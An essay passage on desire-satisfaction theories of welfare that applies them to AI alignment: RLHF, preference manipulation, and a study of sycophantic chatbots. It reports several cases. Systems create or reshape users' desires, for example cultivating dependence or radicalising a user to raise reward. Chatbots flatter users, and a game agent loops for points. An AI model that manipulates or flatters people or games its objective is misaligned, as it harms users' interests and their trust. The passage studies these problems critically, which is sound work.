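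This is only partly convincing. A hedonist may be puzzled about whether such a desire is satisfied, but can still say how well off the person is, whereas a desire theorist cannot. It is also harder to deny that people can want to be badly off. Skow (2009), in *Preferentism and the Paradox of Desire*, imagines a self-loathing man in a bar who fully understands what welfare is and wants his own to be negative. Skow also describes two people. The first wants only that the second be well off, and the second wants only that the first be badly off. The simple theory leads to a contradiction here too, yet neither desire seems impossible.

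Skow's own solution is to let desires be satisfied to a degree, from −1 for complete frustration to 1 for complete satisfaction. The worse off the man is, the more fully his desire to be badly off is satisfied. In the simplest version, if welfare at a moment can range from −100 to 100, the desire is satisfied to degree −W/100, where W is his welfare. His welfare must then fit the equation

W = −6 + 10 × (−W/100)

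which gives about −5.5. He is badly off, his desire to be so is very slightly satisfied, and there is no contradiction. The exact scale does not matter, as long as the degree of satisfaction changes smoothly with welfare. Skow has to deny that anyone could have a desire that is completely satisfied by any negative level of welfare and not satisfied at all otherwise. He also has no general account of when a desire is partly satisfied, though the idea is natural enough for someone who wanted to run a marathon in three hours and took a minute longer.

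Some philosophers base welfare on people's judgments about what is good for them. They can avoid the original paradox, because it is incoherent to judge that being badly off is good for oneself. But switching from desires to judgments does not remove the problem. In *A new paradox for well-being subjectivism*, Davies (2023) describes a man who judges that it would be good for him if fewer than ten of his judgments about his own good were satisfied, when exactly nine of his other judgments are. If this judgment is also satisfied, the total is ten, so it is not satisfied. If it is not satisfied, the total is nine, so it is satisfied.

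### The stranger on the train

Heathwood thinks the simple theory is probably false because it implies that the recovery of Parfit's stranger makes Parfit's own life go better, even though Parfit never learns of it. Heathwood reviews several ways of restricting the theory. Mark Overvold proposed counting only desires for things that could not happen unless the person existed at the time, but this excludes a devoted fan's desire that her team win. Heathwood himself has suggested counting only satisfactions that the person is aware of. This gives the right answer about the stranger, but it implies that a spouse's affair does not harm someone who never finds out and is never affected by it.

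Barrett proposes a different restriction. He thinks a desire can have a target, the person for whose sake one has it, as well as an object and a strength. A father may want his daughter to win an award for her sake or for his own, and the two desires can have the same object and be equally strong. On Barrett's proposal, getting something is good for a person only to the extent that he or she wants it for his or her own sake. Parfit presumably wants the stranger to recover for the stranger's sake, so the recovery does not benefit Parfit. Parents often want their children to do well partly for the parents' own sake, which would explain why they can benefit when their children thrive.

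This may seem circular, because wanting something for one's own sake sounds like wanting it as a benefit to oneself. Barrett answers that the target of a desire is a psychological fact about it and does not depend on what is good for anyone. His example of the grass counter's parent supports him, since the parent wants something for the child's sake without thinking it would increase the child's welfare.

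Barrett's restriction may also help with the guilty man, who probably wants to be badly off for the sake of justice or his victims and not for his own sake. If so, satisfying that desire does not add to his welfare, and the paradox does not arise. But the grass counter presumably wants to count grass for his own sake. Barrett treats such worthless desires as a separate problem and leaves open how to solve it.

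## Manipulated desires and AI systems trained on human preferences

To illustrate artificially aroused desires, Heathwood imagines a man who watches late-night infomercials and comes to want a Flowbee, a haircutting device that attaches to a vacuum cleaner, more than anything else. He wants it only because of the marketing, so it might seem that getting it would do him no good.

Heathwood's answer depends on whether the man still wants the device when it arrives. Often he won't. Sidgwick called such things "Dead Sea apples" and proposed counting only informed desires, since someone who foresaw the disappointment would not want the thing. Heathwood thinks concurrence already deals with these cases, because a desire that has gone by the time its object arrives was never satisfied. If the man still wants the device but broke his budget to buy it, the purchase is bad for him all things considered,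 because he can no longer afford other things he wants. But if he is glad to have it and stays glad, it did benefit him. Heathwood offers this verdict in an anti-paternalist spirit, and holds that a desire is not defective merely because its origin is objectionable.

The simple theory also implies that the advertising can do harm before the product arrives. While the man waits for the parcel, he wants to have the device already and does not, so he is worse off that week than if he had never seen the infomercial. For viewers who want the product but never buy it, this harm may be the main effect.

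A critic might say that the man does not really want the Flowbee, because the desire is inauthentic or conflicts with his true self. Heathwood can make sense of this only if it means that the desire conflicts with many of the man's other desires. In that case satisfying it frustrates the others, and may well be bad for him all things considered. This seems a good account of the late-night shopper, but it works less well for brainwashing, which Heathwood mentions alongside overzealous marketing. If a cult changes one of a recruit's desires, the new desire will conflict with the rest. If it changes nearly all of them, little conflict is left, and the few old desires that remain will be the ones that look inauthentic. Yet most people would think the more thorough manipulation was worse.

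### Parfit's harmless addiction

In 2005 Heathwood set aside a harder case from Parfit. Parfit imagines offering to make your life better by injecting you with an addictive drug. Every morning afterwards, you would wake with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire would be neither pleasant nor painful, and neither would the injections or their after-effects. The desire would become very painful if you had to wait more than an hour, but Parfit would give you ample supplies, so you would never have to. You would satisfy one more strong desire each day, so a theory that adds up satisfactions implies that the drug would make your life better. Parfit found this implausible and suggested counting only global desires.

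Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, points out that this brings back another problem. Suppose you divert a runaway trolley onto yourself to save five strangers. You prefer this outcome, but it isn't the best one for you. A summative theory can explain why, because you lose all your later satisfactions by dying. A theory based only on which life you prefer as a whole seems to imply that you acted in your own interest.

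Heathwood's own proposed solution is to distinguish two senses of "desire" and count only the second toward welfare. A behavioural desire is a disposition to try to bring something about, and its strength depends on which things the person would choose over others. A genuine-attraction desire is for something the person finds appealing or is enthusiastic about, and it is as strong as the appeal. Justin Gosling gave the example of a man who is longing for a walk when he receives a note from a depressed acquaintance and, with a sinking heart, goes to keep the acquaintance company. Since he chose the visit freely, he wanted it more than the walk in the behavioural sense, but it did not appeal to him at all.

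This restriction excludes the desire of Parfit's addict if he merely finds himself reaching for the syringe each morning. He would then be like Warren Quinn's imagined man, who is disposed to turn on any radio he sees and gets nothing out of it. The restriction also explains why someone who spends a month successfully resisting cigarettes has had a bad month, even though he did what he chose to do throughout. One might object that it excludes too much, because a being that pursued its goals without enthusiasm would gain nothing by achieving them. Heathwood accepts this implication. A being that played chess as IBM's computer Deep Blue did, and did not mind losing, would be no better off for winning.

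But Parfit does not say whether the drug appeals to the addict. If it does, Heathwood accepts that the addiction benefits the addict, even if the addict wishes he did not have it. Ordinary addictions interfere with people's work, relationships or health, but this one, by stipulation, does not. Heathwood compares the case to introducing someone to a new food or hobby that they come to love.

The comparison is fair up to a point, but a person can give up a hobby, whereas the addict would be in agony within about an hour. The theory doesn't count that threat against his welfare as long as the supply lasts. It can count the frustration of his wish to be free, if freedom genuinely appeals to him. The drug makes him worse off overall if he feels this wish strongly enough every day, but not if he has only mild regrets.

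### Desires that shrink to fit

People's desires can also adjust to what they expect to get, without anyone planning it. The fox in the fable decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (2016), first published in 1983, named preferences formed this way "adaptive preferences". If the fox stopped wanting the grapes only because he expected to get none, his not wanting them is a weak justification for leaving him without any.

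Many philosophers take such cases as a reason to count only the desires that people would have under better conditions. In *Subjectivism without Idealization and Adaptive Preferences*, Stéphane Lemaire argues instead that it is a mistake to erase or replace people's adapted attitudes by appealing to ideal conditions, whether of autonomy or anything else. He also argues that a theory without such conditions can explain why these people's welfare should not be restricted to getting the little they have come to want.

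The simple theory offers one possible explanation, because it evaluates each alternative by the desires the person would have in it. Suppose a woman who never went to school wants little and gets it, for a total welfare of 20 a year. With an education she would want much more, and would have satisfactions of 70 and frustrations of 20, for a total of 50. So she would be better off with the education even if she does not want it now, and even though her present satisfactions have value. If nobody is going to educate her, however, higher hopes might only add to her frustrations, and the theory would then imply that she is better off having adapted. That may be correct about her welfare, but it does not show that she has been treated justly.

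### What an AI system could be aligned with

Heathwood's two papers are about welfare and propose nothing about AI alignment, which is the attempt to make AI systems act in accordance with human intentions or values. But the people who build these systems also have to decide which desires should count. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes six things that a system could be aligned with:

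- Instructions: it does what the person tells it to do.
- Expressed intentions: it does what the person means.
- Revealed preferences: it does what the person's behaviour suggests he or she prefers.
- Informed preferences: it does what the person would want it to do if rational and informed.
- Interests: it does what is objectively best for the person.
- Values: it does what it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines this.

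An AI system that follows instructions literally can go badly wrong. One system, trained to maximise its score in a boat-racing game, went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. People's intentions may also be misinformed or harmful. Their revealed preferences reflect choices made out of ignorance, addiction or impatience, and include adaptive preferences and the wish to see others suffer.

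Counting only informed preferences would remove many of these errors. But Gabriel, following Hume, points out that desires to harm oneself or others can survive full information, as the grass counter's desire can. Some philosophers hold that a rational person must also have worthwhile ends, but Gabriel thinks this is too contested to rely on. A system aligned with people's interests would not help them harm themselves, but it might help them steal, since stealing can be in one's interest. Gabriel therefore favours aligning AI with moral principles that let people direct it within limits.

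Even if Heathwood is right about welfare, people's revealed preferences can differ from their interests. A system that followed a thirsty hiker's choices would direct her to the polluted river, whereas one that served her interests would warn her. His later theory adds another reason for caution because, as Heathwood notes, people's choices can differ from what genuinely attracts them. Even a complete record of what someone clicks on could therefore be a poor guide to how well that person is doing.

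Developers commonly train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare or rate responses, a "reward model" learns to predict their judgments, and the developers train the chatbot to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) observes that the raters usually judge whether a response is helpful, truthful or harmless, rather than say what they want for their own lives. According to the paper, such judgments are a reasonable guide for narrow tasks but not for an assistant that helps someone over many years.

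Over a period that long, people's preferences change. When they change through learning, a system could aim at what the person would want if better informed. But preferences also change through drift, deliberate choice, or adaptation to an oppressive or addictive environment, and the later preferences may then be no better informed than the earlier ones. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead train the system to meet agreed standards for a good assistant. Such an assistant would help people make informed choices without trying to optimise their lives, and would let their values develop without manipulating them. It might also refuse to harm others.

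They acknowledge that the line between legitimate and illegitimate change is not obvious, and someone still has to decide what counts as manipulation. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) make a related complaint in *Full-Stack Alignment* about attempts to clean up preference data. The data mix people's values with impulse, addiction and social pressure, and any rule for removing the unwanted parts has to rely on outside judgments about value. Heathwood's distinction between the two senses of desire is a partial exception, because it is purely psychological. It might filter out compulsive scrolling, but it could not filter out an enthusiasm that the system itself had created.

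### When the system creates the desire

As an illustration with made-up numbers, suppose a woman wants, with intensity 8, to be reconciled with her sister. An AI system could help her try, with even odds of success. Or it could get her to want a daily chat with it, at intensity 3, and then satisfy this desire every day for thirty days. If we count the reconciliation once and each chat once, the simple sum gives:

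helping her = (0.5 × 8) − (0.5 × 8) = 0

creating the desire = 30 × 3 = 90

So the system does far better by creating a desire that it can easily satisfy. But this calculation leaves out her desire for a reconciliation, which the chats crowd out. If we count its frustration once, the second option is worth 90 − 8 = 82. If she misses her sister on each of the thirty days, it is worth 90 − (30 × 8) = −150. Helping her is still worth 0 when we count the reconciliation over the same thirty days, so it is now clearly better.

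But if the chats also make her stop caring about her sister, she has no desire about her sister left to be frustrated, and the total goes back to 90. To do better than that, the system would need about a 69 per cent chance of bringing about a reconciliation that she would keep wanting for the whole month. Heathwood counts only desires that involve genuine attraction, so the 90 would fall to zero if she merely felt compelled to open the app, but not if she looked forward to it. As with the cult, the theory gives the least reason to object when the manipulation is most complete.

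A defender of the theory can accept the 90 and still say that the system should not do this. As in Heathwood's reply to Moore, a claim about welfare does not settle what anyone morally ought to do. The system might deceive the woman or act without her consent, and her sister has interests too. The sum alone therefore does not show that a developer should build such a system. A developer whose only aim is to maximise users' welfare cannot give this answer. The answer also will not satisfy someone who thinks that the woman herself is worse off for having lost interest in her sister.

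A formal model of the same problem appears in Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In a standard model of reinforcement learning, a fixed reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation, and the system learns to maximise the total. Carroll and colleagues let the reward function depend on the person's state of mind at the time, θₜ, which the system's actions can change. One natural objective is then to maximise

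R(θ₀) + R(θ₁) + R(θ₂) + …

where R(θₜ) is the reward for what the system does at time t, as the person evaluates it at that time. In their example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. At first he hates this, and the reward is −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and from then on he values each further dose at 100. Over ten steps the total is −100 + (9 × 100) = 800, so the best policy is to convert him. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning implicitly pursue this objective when they maximise clicks over time.

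The objective has nearly the same form as the simple desire theory with concurrence, on which the value of each moment also depends on the desires a person has at that moment. The two are not equivalent, since a click may not reflect any basic desire. But because their forms are so similar, a developer could not avoid Bob's conversion merely by replacing clicks with a perfect measure of concurrent satisfaction.

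Judging everything by Bob's initial preferences would protect him in this case, but it can also lock in preferences that people would be better off losing. If a man starts out endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought, a therapy chatbot trained on his initial preferences might encourage them. The numbers also don't show which influence is objectionable, because the same numbers could describe a teacher who gets a reluctant child to love reading. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find that each either leads to undesirable influence or is so cautious that a system following it would often do nothing.

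### Do people prefer responses that serve them badly?

If people give high ratings to responses that are bad for them, training on those ratings will tend to produce more such responses. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, looked for this in advice about personal conflicts. They tested eleven models, including OpenAI's GPT-5, on requests for advice and descriptions of questionable behaviour. One set was 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose users had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models said the writer was not at fault in 51 per cent of these posts. The version published in *Science* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues 2026) reports that across the whole study the models affirmed people's actions 49 per cent more often than humans did. Newer models have since replaced those tested, so the rates may have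 changed.

The researchers then measured the effects on people in three experiments, which had 2,405 participants in the published version. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in a conflict taken from the forum and read a response that either took their side or agreed with the human verdict. Those who read the flattering response rated themselves about 2 points more in the right on a seven-point scale and were about 1.5 points less willing to apologise or make amends. In another, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. Those with the flattering chatbot rated themselves about 1 point more in the right and were about half a point less willing to make amends. They also rated the quality of the responses 9 per cent higher and their likelihood of using the chatbot again 13 per cent higher.

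These results do not quite show that people prefer to be badly served. In the live experiment, Cheng and colleagues instructed the other chatbot to treat the user's actions as unjustified and morally unacceptable. The experiment therefore compared a flattering chatbot with a critical one, and we cannot tell how people would have rated a balanced one. The conflicts were also deliberately ambiguous, so some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. And the study measured what people said they would do, rather than whether they made amends or how their lives went.

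Suppose, though, that some of them should have apologised. On the simple theory, the effect on their welfare depends on what else they wanted. Someone who wants to keep a friend may lose far more by not apologising than he gains from an hour of reassurance. People who ask for advice may also want an honest outside opinion, and Cheng and colleagues found that participants described the flattering chatbot as objective and fair about as often as the critical one. If they wanted honesty for its own sake, the flattery frustrated that desire without their knowing it. Unnoticed frustrations reduce welfare on the simple theory, so it can explain why a pleased user may have been badly served. Heathwood's suggested restriction to satisfactions that a person is aware of would make this harder to explain.

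### Limits on how far a system may change people

Rather than look for the right preferences to satisfy, some researchers want to limit how a system may change them. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose that a system should try to improve a person's well-being, but only in ways that meet five constraints:

- Inner coherence: it does not create too much conflict between short-term wants and longer-term goals and values.
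- Reflective endorsement: the person would not look back on the outcome with too much regret.
- Bounded influence: it does not change the person's preferences too much or too quickly.
- Epistemic integrity: it does not make the person's factual beliefs less accurate.
- Empowerment: when it is uncertain what the person wants, it keeps the person's options open.

The test of inner coherence resembles Heathwood's reading of inauthentic desires, and a thorough manipulation can pass it for the same reason. Reflective endorsement has a similar weakness, because Kanwal and Tran assess the outcome by the preferences the person ends up with, and Bob the conspiracy theorist may have no regrets. Epistemic integrity would probably protect Bob, since the system gives him false beliefs, but not the woman who loses interest in her sister, since she need not believe anything false.

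Bounded influence is the constraint most likely to help her. For each time t, let Δ(t) be the distance between the preferences we would expect her to have with the system and those we would expect under some baseline, such as minimal intervention. The constraint then requires that

Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δ at every t

where B limits the total change and δ limits the change at any one time. If her attachment to her sister would otherwise have lasted, erasing it within a month might well exceed the limits.

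Kanwal and Tran present their proposal as a sketch for others to develop, and they do not specify the distance measure, the limits or the baseline. They suggest that the baseline for an educational system might be a human tutor, who would also change a pupil's preferences, and they warn that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable for someone who is already addicted or suffering discrimination. Limiting all influence equally would protect the woman's love for her sister, but also the low hopes of someone who has adapted to deprivation.
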